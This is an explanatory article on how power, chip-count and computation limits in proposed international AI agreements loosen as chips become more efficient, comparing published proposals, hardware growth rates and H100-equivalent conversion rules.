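# Keeping power and chip-count limits in AI agreements meaningful as hardware improves

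## What a power or chip limit controls, and why it loosens over time

Developers train a modern artificial intelligence (AI) system by running an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised processors, called accelerators or AI chips, for weeks or months. The chips use electricity, as do the cooling and networking equipment around them. A government that wants to slow or cap AI development can therefore limit the arithmetic, the chips or the electricity. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several international agreements that would do so, but none is in force.

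A limit on chips or electricity loosens over time because each new generation of chips performs more operations per chip and per watt. A treaty that allows 10,000 chips, or 10 megawatts (MW) of data-centre power, therefore allows more computation every year even if its text stays the same. Drafters can correct for this by counting chips in a common unit that reflects their speed, by writing scheduled or formula-based changes into the limit, or by giving some body the power to revise it.

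"Compute" can mean either hardware or the amount of calculation used to train a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Institute for Law & AI) uses it for both, and the difference matters when writing a limit. The reason to limit compute is that models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which proposes an international mechanism for pausing AI development, reports that the computation behind leading models grew 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. It favors a compute threshold over tests for dangerous abilities because tests miss failures that nobody thought to look for, while a regulator can act on computation before a dangerous model exists. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) also calls for a cap, but concedes that computation is only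 a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

### From megawatts to a training run

FLOP (floating-point operations) counts arithmetic operations in total. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them. A training run has a size in FLOP, much as a journey has a length, and a data centre has a speed in FLOP/s. Three short formulas lead from a building's electricity supply to the largest model that its owner can train there:

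- chips = facility power ÷ facility power per chip
- capacity (FLOP/s) = chips × operations per second per chip
- training computation (FLOP) = capacity × utilisation × time

Facility power per chip is higher than the chip's own power rating because it includes the chip's share of the power used by the server, the network and the cooling. Utilisation, the fraction of the advertised speed that a real training run achieves, is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that inspectors look at memory speed and the bandwidth between chips as secondary checks, but they think both are too complex and variable to use as the trigger for a pause.

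Putting the three formulas together gives:

training computation = facility power × (operations per second per chip ÷ facility power per chip) × utilisation × time

The term in brackets is compute per megawatt, apart from the choice of units. Chipmakers raise it with every generation. A megawatt limit fixes facility power but does not restrict anything else in the formula, including time. An owner who can wait twice as long can train a model with twice as much computation at the same power.

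### Four quantities a treaty can fix

A treaty can cap the total FLOP used to train a model, the FLOP/s installed at a site, the number of chips, or the power in megawatts.

A cap on total training FLOP does not loosen when chips improve. A chip twice as fast reaches a cap of 10^25 FLOP in half the time, but the cap stays the same. A cap on installed FLOP/s also holds, since an owner with faster chips reaches it with fewer of them. Better hardware does make either cap cheaper to break. Aguirre accepts, as a drawback of his own plan, that a computation limit will apply to smaller and smaller clusters as hardware gets faster, and eventually perhaps to single processors. He cites a finding that the same performance has cost about 30% less each year. If that continued, the hardware for a violation would cost about a sixth as much after five years, many more people could afford it, and it would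 take up less space.

A cap on the number of chips loosens as each chip gets faster. Aguirre estimates that running an already trained model at 10^18 FLOP/s takes about 1,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or about 100 of its newer B200s. By that estimate, a treaty that allowed 1,000 chips would allow about ten times the capacity after a switch from H100s to B200s. Part of that gap probably comes from storing numbers in fewer bits, which speeds up the arithmetic, and a fair count of chips has to allow for this.

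A cap on megawatts loosens with compute per megawatt.

### Ten megawatts over five years

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors might enforce AI agreements, treats 10 MW as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 1 kilowatt (kW) of facility power per chip. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose that compute per megawatt rises from that level by 40% a year, roughly the historical pace for leading chips, that the owner of a 10 MW site always uses the newest chips, and that a training run lasts 100 days at 50% utilisation.

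| Year | H100-equivalents in 10 MW | Capacity (FLOP/s) | 100-day training run (FLOP) | Power needed for the year-0 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 9.9 × 10^18 | 4.3 × 10^25 | 10 MW |
| 1 | 14,000 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 6.0 × 10^25 | 7.1 MW |
| 2 | 19,600 | 1.9 × 10^19 | 8.4 × 10^25 | 5.1 MW |
| 3 | 27,400 | 2.7 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3.6 MW |
| 4 | 38,400 | 3.8 × 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.6 MW |
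| 5 | 53,800 | 5.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 1.9 MW |

After five years, the 10 MW limit allows about 54,000 H100-equivalents. To keep allowing only the original amount of computing power, it would have had to fall by about 29% every year, to 1.9 MW. In year 0, the site would need more than six years to perform 10^27 FLOP, the level at which some proposals would ban training. With the chips of year 5, it would need about fourteen months.

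If each chip needed 1.4 kW of facility power, the site would start with about 7,100 chips, but growth over five years would still be 5.4-fold. Changing the annual growth rate has a large effect, giving a five-year multiple of 3.7 at 30% and 7.6 at 50%. Constant replacement is the least realistic assumption. Owners keep chips for several years, so a real site would run a mix of generations and lag behind the table. A negotiator still has to plan for the table's figures, since the limit permits them and the other side is free to reach them.

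### Why negotiators might still choose megawatts or chips

Nobody can measure FLOP from outside a building, so inspectors checking a cap on training computation have to know what the chips inside are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a more automatic method, in which a secure processor beside each chip counts the chip's operations and attaches a receipt to every intermediate result, so that an auditor can add up the receipts behind a finished model. That hardware does not exist yet, and they expect it to take several years of research. They also warn that a developer might split one large training run into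 many small ones, each under the cap of the device that performs it.

Electricity and heat are harder to hide. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents sheds about 10 MW of heat through arrays of cooling towers or large chillers, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. A small building with a large cooling plant therefore looks odd in satellite images, which a state with its own satellite can take without anyone's permission. Electricity records are a second check, because a data centre's load hardly changes between day and night, although cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills have flat loads too. All of these signs weaken quickly below about 10 MW.

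New AI chips can be counted because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a handful of factories could count new AI chips as they left. Even without inspection powers, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, as Koopmanschap and Barten report. But knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal which building it is in, and the other 4.5 million chips could supply many hidden sites.

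The venture capitalist Albert Wenger's proposal depends on this visibility. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Continuations, he calls for the United States and China to limit how many gigawatts (GW) of additional data centres anyone can build. He argues that the next step in the race is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own better successors, and that this step depends on massive additions of capacity. If so, even a coarse limit would delay it significantly.

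Wenger models verification on the regime around the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States would declare their gigawatt-scale data centres as they now declare nuclear sites. Inspectors would account for processors and memory as they account for fissile material, and a new organisation would visit the sites. Wenger thinks this would be easier than nuclear verification, since a gigawatt data centre is visible from space and chips pass through only a few chokepoints. Other countries could join and build more, enough to serve their own populations.

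Wenger doesn't specify how many gigawatts his limit would allow or how to adjust it. The lack of an adjustment rule matters because the limit applies only to added gigawatts. If computing per watt improves 40% a year, even a total freeze on new gigawatts would let owners raise the capacity of their existing sites more than fivefold in five years by replacing the chips. The freeze would stop only growth from new buildings and power lines. That is a large share of current growth, so the delay could still be worthwhile, but it would shrink with each generation of chips.

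Some campaigners for much stricter rules dislike the approach altogether. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour write for ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. They reject a ban on new data centres in the United States because, they argue, it does not address the risk directly and would still allow dangerous AI to be built. Wenger's limit would bind China as well, but their objection partly applies to it too, because existing sites can be refitted.

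### What the published proposals would limit

Most of the other proposals cap computation. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), ControlAI's plan for averting extinction risk from AI for at least twenty years, caps both training FLOP and FLOP/s, as does Aguirre's proposal. The table below compares them with the MIRI draft, Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Wenger. H100-equivalents are FLOP/s divided by 989 trillion and rounded.

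| Proposal | Training computation (FLOP) | Speed (FLOP/s) | Speed in H100-equivalents | Chips or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Ban above 10^24; approval and monitoring from 10^22 | No figure | – | At most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities |
| *A Narrow Path* (second-hand figures) | Ban above 10^27; licence above 10^25 | Ban above 10^19; licence above 10^17 | 10,000; 100 | No figure |
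| Aguirre | Cap at 10^27; reporting above 10^25 | Cap at 10^20 on the speed of a running model; reporting above 10^18 | 100,000; 1,000 | No figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, as an example | 10^20, as an example | 100,000 | Production quotas, without a figure |
| Wenger | None | None | – | Cap on new gigawatts, without a figure |

The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from a table by Koopmanschap and Barten that collects the thresholds of several proposals. The table is useful but differs from the originals in places. It lists 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit for Al Ramiah and colleagues, who mention that number only as an example of what regulatory proposals cite, and as a level that triggers closer scrutiny. It also lists Aguirre as proposing a licensing regime above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, but he asks developers to report.

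Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s limits the rate at which a model computes its outputs, not the size of a data centre. A company could own a million H100s under his rule, provided that no model ran faster than the cap. His 10^27 FLOP cap covers all the computation that goes into an output. Under the appendix on the *Keep the Future Human* website, the count includes training, data preparation and the computation behind any other AI system's outputs used in them, and it stops only where a human has significantly changed the material.

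The MIRI draft limits both training compute and the number of chips an owner can run unmonitored, and counting those chips in H100-equivalents keeps the two limits consistent as hardware improves. It sets the training ban at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the level of near-frontier models of 2025 such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24), because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about four years at 50% utilisation to perform 10^24 FLOP, so an owner who stays within the unmonitored allowance cannot get near the ban in a useful amount of time. If the draft had said "sixteen chips" instead, chips ten times as fast would have cut the four years to about five months.

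The proposed thresholds have changed considerably. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), a draft treaty, would have started regulation at 10^21 FLOP and imposed a ban at 10^24. *A Narrow Path*, a later plan with Miotti as lead author, sets its ban a thousand times higher, if Koopmanschap and Barten have its figure right. The draft treaty also defined FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Much AI training now uses 16 or fewer bits, so a treaty with that definition would need a conversion rule.

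Every cap on computing speed becomes harder to police as chips become more energy-efficient. *A Narrow Path* would impose its ban at 10^19 FLOP/s, which today takes about 10 MW, a size satellites can usually detect. If efficiency improves 40% a year, the same speed would take 1.9 MW in five years.

### US-China talks in late 2026

Wenger wrote with Chinese President Xi Jinping's September 2026 visit to the United States in mind. On 8 September, before the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the US side in a dialogue on AI, said that the United States could not pause because China would not. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) still urged both governments to explore pacing. It suggested five results: an emergency channel, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group, open publication of safety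 research and a joint statement by the two presidents. None of them is a cap on power, chips or computation. It also observed that the open letter behind the debate, signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, left the means of "pacing" undefined.

By November the two presidents had agreed on something narrower. Bessent said on 20 November, after their meeting in Shenzhen, that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Reuters in The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Four days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The reported results include no limit on megawatts, chip numbers or FLOP, and there is no public sign that the two governments are negotiating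 one.

The chip restrictions would complicate such a negotiation. Equal megawatts give two countries equal computation only if their chips perform equally well per watt, and Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind. If Chinese chips delivered half the computation per watt, a treaty with identical power limits would leave China with half the computing capacity, and American export controls would help keep it there. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A limit in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents would allow both sides the same computing capacity, but each would have to let the other's inspectors find out which chips are in its buildings.

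## How fast computation per chip and per megawatt is rising

Epoch AI has published several growth rates that a treaty's drafters might use. Its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the most efficient chips have doubled their operations per second per watt about every two years, the rate used in the ten-megawatt example. Its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), published eleven months earlier, gives a doubling every three years, or 26% a year. Epoch AI also reports that speed per chip, regardless of power, has risen 36% a year on 16-bit numbers (FP16). The 40% figure is still current, since Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a page with entries up to September 2026, repeats it.

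The difference between 26% and 40% annual growth matters over the life of a treaty. After five years, the limit in the ten-megawatt example would have to fall to 3.2 MW at the slower rate and to 1.9 MW at the faster one.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from number format, since chips process shorter numbers faster. The 2023 estimate is based on the speed of 43 chips on 32-bit numbers (FP32) in their ordinary processing cores. Since 2017, NVIDIA's data-centre chips have also had tensor cores, which suit AI because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, mostly with 16 bits or fewer. An H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second on FP32 in its ordinary cores and 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers (FP16) in its tensor cores, so an estimate that excludes tensor cores misses much of the improvement in AI performance. The 2024 estimate also covers only the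 leading chips, while the 2023 one averages over the chips that researchers commonly used.

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues find much faster growth across 102 NVIDIA data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. FP16 speed rose 62% a year across all the chips and 69% a year for the best chip of each year. Performance per watt rose 55% a year for the best chips. The researchers treat ordinary and tensor cores as one series because they compete for space on the same chip. Epoch separates the two, so its 36% leaves out the jump that tensor cores brought. Epoch's data also cover about 170 devices from many makers, including some that few AI developers use.

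The pooled rate of 69% a year probably describes past growth better than it predicts future growth, because it includes a real but one-time speed-up of roughly ten times from 16-bit hardware and tensor cores. Spread over eighteen years, that speed-up is equivalent to growth of about 14% a year, and without it the pooled rate would be nearer 48%.

The highest growth rate in circulation is 138% a year, known as "Huang's law" after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It is based on a thousandfold gain in speed between a 2016 chip working on 16-bit numbers and a 2024 chip that works on 4-bit numbers and skips zeros. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes a chip about four times as fast, and skipping zeros can double that, so a factor of about eight in the gain comes from easier arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that bit lengths can keep shrinking.

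| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | FP32 per watt, common AI chips | 26% | 3.2× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Speed per watt, leading chips | 40% | 5.4× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | FP16 per watt, best NVIDIA chip of each year | 55% | 9.1× |
| Epoch AI | FP16 per chip, many makers | 36% | 4.7× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | FP16 per chip, best NVIDIA chip of each year | 69% | 14× |
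| Huang's law | Speed per chip in the shortest format available | 138% | 76× |

A limit on chip numbers loosens faster than a limit on power, because each generation of chips also draws more electricity. The rated power of NVIDIA's best chips rose 8.6% a year, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. Drafters shouldn't pair Epoch's figures for yearly growth in computation, 36% per chip and 40% per watt, which seem to imply the reverse but describe different sets of chips.

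### From the A100 to Blackwell

The next table lists NVIDIA's flagship chips since 2020, with one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) for comparison. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second. A dash means that the chip does not support the format or that its maker has not published the figure.

| Chip and release date | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Rated power | FP16 per watt | Shortest format per watt |
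|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, May 2020 | 310 | – | – | 400 W | 0.8 | 0.8 (FP16) |
| H100, September 2022 | 990 | 1,980 | – | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 (FP8) |
| B200 (Blackwell), March 2024 | 2,200 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 1,000 W | 2.2 | 9.0 (FP4) |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra), August 2025 | 2,250–2,500 | 4,500 | 14,000 | 1,100 W | 2.0–2.3 | 12.7 (FP4) |
| Google TPU v6e, May 2024 | 920 | – | – | – | – | – |

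The B300's FP16 speed is a range because the sources disagree. Epoch AI lists 2,500 trillion operations per second. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the FP8 speed at 4,500 trillion, which implies an FP16 speed of 2,250 trillion, since a chip normally runs FP16 at half its FP8 speed. The 2,500 trillion figure may be for a faster version of the chip.

FP16 operations per watt rose by about 80% from the A100 to the H100 and by more than half from the H100 to the B200. Then they barely moved. With the B300, NVIDIA put its effort into 4-bit arithmetic, which became more than 50% faster, and cut back the 64-bit units that scientists use. The yearly rate since the H100 therefore depends almost entirely on which format a treaty counts:

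| What the treaty counts | H100 | B300 | Gain per chip, per year | Gain per watt, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 in ordinary cores | 67 | 80 | 6% | −9% |
| FP8 | 1,980 | 4,500 | 33% | 14% |
| FP16 | 990 | 2,250–2,500 | 33–38% | 14–18% |
| Speed multiplied by bit length (TPP) | 15,800 | 56,000 | 55% | 32% |
| Shortest format each chip supports | 1,980 | 14,000 | 96% | 68% |

At the 16-bit and 8-bit precisions that developers use for much of their training, the performance per watt of NVIDIA's flagship chip has recently grown at less than half of Epoch's figure of 40% a year. This comparison covers only two chips over three years, so it is cruder than a trend based on a hundred chips. Developers use 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models, so a treaty about training and a treaty about deployment could reasonably use quite different rates.

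The fastest chip is not always the most efficient. In October 2024, Meta's MTIA was the most efficient chip at 16 bits, at up to 2.1 trillion operations per second per watt, but its second version runs at less than a fifth of an H100's speed. In 2025, AMD's MI355X was 12% faster than the B300 at FP16 but had a 27% higher power rating. A limit on chip count would push owners towards chips like AMD's, and a limit on megawatts towards chips like Meta's, so the first needs an index that tracks the fastest chip and the second needs one that tracks the most efficient.

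The early performance figures for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, came from NVIDIA. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, compared them with figures for earlier systems before independent results existed. It noted that NVIDIA had committed to submitting verifiable numbers to InferenceX, a public benchmark, by the third quarter of 2026. An index based on chipmakers' announcements would change before anyone had checked the figures.

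### Progress comes in steps, and the installed stock lags

NVIDIA releases a new flagship chip every year or two, and its best chip stays the same between releases. An index growing smoothly at 40% a year from the A100's launch would have risen 2.2-fold by the time the H100 appeared, while efficiency had not changed. The H100 then raised efficiency by 80% in one step.

The computing power that buyers get per dollar also rises in jumps. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more computing power each year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. But the gain was only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. These figures are per dollar rather than per watt, but the timing of the switch would affect a power limit in the same way. The H100 and its close relative the H200 fell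 from 86% of spending in the last quarter of 2023 to 1% two years later. The GB300, a Blackwell Ultra version, first appears in the second quarter of 2025 and made up more than half of spending by the fourth.

Google's chips also got faster in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter than in the second, but twice as much total computing power, so the average TPU shipped was about 20% faster.

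Sales figures are a poor guide to the chips already in data centres, which change more slowly. How far the installed stock trails the newest chips in efficiency depends on how fast the stock is growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency improves 40% a year, the power needs of the chips sold grow about 1.8-fold a year. If both rates hold steady and nobody retires a chip, the average watt in the stock supports about 63% as much computing as a watt spent on the newest chips, which puts the stock about 16 months behind.

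Estimates of the world's stock of AI chips allow a rough check of this. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold up to the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, including cooling and other overhead. The Decoder reported from Epoch's data that the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents at about the same date. That makes about 2 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.1 or 1.2 kW for a B300 with the same allowance for overhead, so the stock was somewhat under 60% as efficient as the newest chip.

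A treaty that froze total power would lengthen the lag between installed chips and the newest ones, because owners could add new chips only by replacing old ones. An owner who replaced a fifth of a site's power each year would run a mix of chips about 48% as efficient as the newest, or 26 months behind. The site's computing capacity would grow more slowly than the frontier in the first years after the freeze, while its chips aged, and then at the same 40% a year, from a lower level.

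Negotiators therefore have to choose what the index follows. If it follows the newest chip, an owner with an ordinary mix gets about half the computing power that the limit intends. If it follows the average of the stock, an owner who buys only new chips gets about twice the intended amount. Allowing too much is more dangerous in an agreement meant to stop anyone from racing ahead, although allowing too little gives owners a reason to complain every year.

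### From the chip to the building

The chip's own power is less than half of what the building uses. For a data centre at peak load, Epoch AI multiplies three factors:

- 1.53 for the rest of the server, such as its ordinary processors and the links between chips
- 1.14 for network switches and other computing equipment outside the servers
- 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses

Together these factors multiply chip power by 2.44, so the accelerators draw about 40% of the total. An H100 rated at 700 watts would need about 1.7 kW of facility power, and a 10 MW building would hold around 5,900 of them. The round figure of 1 kW per H100-equivalent, which gave 10,000 for the same building, is closer to what Blackwell chips achieve. Epoch took the server and network factors from NVIDIA's GB200 systems, and other equipment will differ. Air-cooled and water-cooled chillers alone can differ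 in efficiency by a factor of two.

Building improvements do not compound the way chip improvements do. If an owner cut the ratio of total site power to computing-equipment power from 1.4 to 1.1, which would take very good cooling, the site could run 27% more chips, but the owner could make that gain only once. At 40% a year, chip efficiency rises by more than 27% in nine months. An index for a megawatt limit can therefore track chip efficiency and treat overhead as a one-off correction.

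A treaty needs to state where power is measured. A ten-megawatt limit measured at the computing equipment allows 40% more chips than the same limit measured at the grid connection. Rated chip power is a poor substitute for either measurement, because manufacturers set it as a cooling requirement, with their own safety margins, and a chip's average draw is usually lower.

In 2023 Epoch estimated utilisation, the share of a chip's advertised speed that AI training achieves, at between 20% and 70%, depending on the model and how developers split it across chips. Slow memory may hold utilisation down. The speed at which chips read from memory doubled only every four years in Epoch's data, and among NVIDIA's best chips FP16 speed per unit of memory bandwidth rose 30% a year. Chips can therefore do more and more arithmetic for each number they fetch, so an index built on advertised speed may overstate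 what a training run gains.

For running models, the error seems to go the other way. In November 2026, Epoch published an index that rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. NVIDIA claims in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* that its GB300 system delivers up to 25 times the performance per watt of the H100's generation on leading open models, although the chips' best rated speeds per watt differ by a factor of about 4.5. The 25-fold figure is the manufacturer's best case, but even part of that gain would mean that a limit indexed to FLOP/s was letting deployment grow much faster than its drafters thought.

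### What whole AI supercomputers show

Measurements of complete systems avoid some of these problems because they cover machines that were actually built. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. Their power needs doubled each year over much the same period, and the largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 MW. Together, these rates imply that performance per watt rose 25% a year. A direct estimate from the same systems puts the gain at 34% a year, almost all of it from better chips. Rounding can't explain the whole difference. A likelier reason is that the separate trends are based on different sets of machines, since owners do not always disclose power.

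Both figures are below the 40% for leading chips, as expected for buildings that mix chip generations. For a limit on the power of large sites, 25% to 34% is probably the best guide to what owners achieve in practice, and 40% to what they could achieve by always buying the leading chips.

Performance in the supercomputer data has grown 2.5-fold each year since 2019, but it would have grown by at most about a third each year if the owners had been unable to add power.

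### The physical limit

Efficiency cannot improve forever. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient conventional silicon chips can become. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors.) Its model adds up the heat from a chip's two main sources, switching transistors and charging the tiny wires that carry data between them. Each quantity in the model, such as the energy per switch or the length of the wires, was drawn at random many times from a range of values.

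The paper's middle estimate is 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule at 16 bits, about 200 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. It gives a 50% chance that improvement will stop before that point, and an overall range of 50 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. The paper presents its model as a first pass. The model covers only conventional chips, and a shift to something like adiabatic computing, which recovers part of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat, could exceed the estimated limit.

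If efficiency grows 40% a year from the H100's release, chips would reach the middle estimate of the limit, 200 times the H100's efficiency, in about 2038. They would reach the low estimate of 50 times around 2034 and the high estimate of 1,000 times around 2043. If efficiency instead doubles every three years, chips would reach 200 times in about 2045. At the 14–18% a year of the latest FP16 figures, they would reach it in the 2050s or later.

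The ceiling limits how far an uncorrected power cap can drift, but it is very high. At 200 times the H100's efficiency, with the same overhead, a 10 MW building would run about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The largest data centre in the world in late 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million. A treaty meant to last for decades could also still be in force after chips stop improving. If it kept making a fixed yearly cut in megawatts, it would then reduce the amount of computation allowed.

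## Counting different chips in one unit: the H100-equivalent

Owners hold chips from several makers and several generations, so a limit on chip numbers needs an exchange rate between them. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, and restating a limit in it takes four steps:

- choose a measure of speed and record the H100's score on it
- find the score of every other chip model on the same measure
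- divide that score by the H100's to get a conversion factor
- multiply each factor by the number of chips of that model and add up the results

Suppose a treaty caps each party at 10,000 chips when everyone uses H100s. If the cap is restated as 10,000 H100-equivalents, a party that switches to B200s, each about 2.2 times as fast, may run about 4,500 of them. Converting a power limit to H100-equivalents also requires the facility power per H100-equivalent on the day of signing. Estimates range from 1 to 1.7 kW, so negotiators would have to agree on a figure once, and later efficiency gains would not loosen the converted limit.

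### The TPP formula

The measure of speed usually comes from US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced Total Processing Performance (TPP) to help decide which chips need an export licence:

TPP = 2 × non-sparse MacTOPS × bit length

A MAC, or multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Most of the computation in a neural network consists of this step. Each MAC counts as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. MacTOPS is the number of MACs a chip can perform per second, in trillions, and the bit length is the length, in bits, of the numbers it multiplies.

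An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion MACs, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so its TPP is the same apart from rounding.

A "non-sparse" count excludes any speed-up from skipping zeros. NVIDIA's specification sheet for the H100 gives 1,979 trillion FP16 operations per second, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers, so an inspector who used it unhalved would count each H100 as two. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a design for a system that meters computing capacity, halves the figure and notes that AMD does the same when it compares NVIDIA's chips with its own.

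### Converting other chips

The table gives conversion factors for seven chips. The figures for NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X come from *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by Introl, a company that installs data-centre hardware. The TPP column uses each chip's highest score across number formats.

| Chip | FP16 speed (trillion per second) | Factor by FP16 speed | TPP | Factor by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
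| H100 | 989 | 1.00 | 15,824 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 1.00 | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 1.31 | 20,800 | 1.31 |
| B200 | 2,200 | 2.22 | 36,000 | 2.28 |
| B300 | 2,250–2,500 | 2.28–2.53 | 56,000 | 3.54 |
| Google TPU v6e | 920 | 0.93 | 14,720 | 0.93 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 800 | 0.81 | 12,800 | 0.81 |

The Huawei row is the least certain because it relies on a rounded figure that no independent laboratory has publicly confirmed. This uncertainty hardly matters for a large system. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of these chips, or about 310 H100-equivalents, and would still count as about 31 if the chips' true speed were a tenth of the published figure.

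Adding up a mixed cluster is simple arithmetic:

| Chip | Number | Factor by FP16 speed | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| B200 | 2 | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| TPU v6e | 4 | 0.93 | 3.72 |
| Ascend 910C | 4 | 0.81 | 3.24 |
| Total | 14 | | 15.41 |

This cluster falls just below 16 H100-equivalents, the level at which inspections would begin under the MIRI draft. If the owner replaces the two B200s with two B300s, the total by FP16 speed becomes 15.5 or 16.0, depending on which published speed for the B300 is right. By TPP it becomes 18.0, because the B300's high TPP comes from its 4-bit arithmetic.

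It is unclear from the draft which figure applies. Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FP16 operations per second "or" a TPP of 15,824. The two are interchangeable for an H100 but not for a B300. They add up clusters by TPP, which suggests that TPP should apply, but they give no rule for a chip whose TPP depends on the number format. An owner could keep four B300s without inspection if the highest score is used, or six or seven if FP16 speed is used.

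### The covered chip cluster

Scher and colleagues use the unit to define a "covered chip cluster", which an owner may keep only in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. This is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or they are networked to work on a job together.

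Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so chips in different homes do not become a cluster just by being online. Within a data centre, 25 gigabits per second is slow. An H100 exchanges data with other chips in its server at 900 gigabytes per second, nearly 300 times as fast.

Chips can form a covered cluster just by being in the same building. Four university groups that each keep eight H100s on one site would together have one, even if their machines never exchanged data. Scher and colleagues' examples include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, a pod of 32 TPU v6e chips (about 30 H100-equivalents), the CloudMatrix 384 and NVIDIA's 72-chip GB200 NVL72.

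The draft has a small gap at exactly 16 H100-equivalents. Its definition covers clusters above 16, while its article on consolidating chips allows clusters below 16 to stay unmonitored. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers add up to exactly 16, so this is probably the most common cluster size near the threshold.

The main reason for choosing 16 is time. Scher and colleagues assume training on 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s then perform:

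16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At that speed, the owner reaches the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and its ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in two years. People with undeclared chips could thus do small training runs, but a prohibited run would take too long to be practical.

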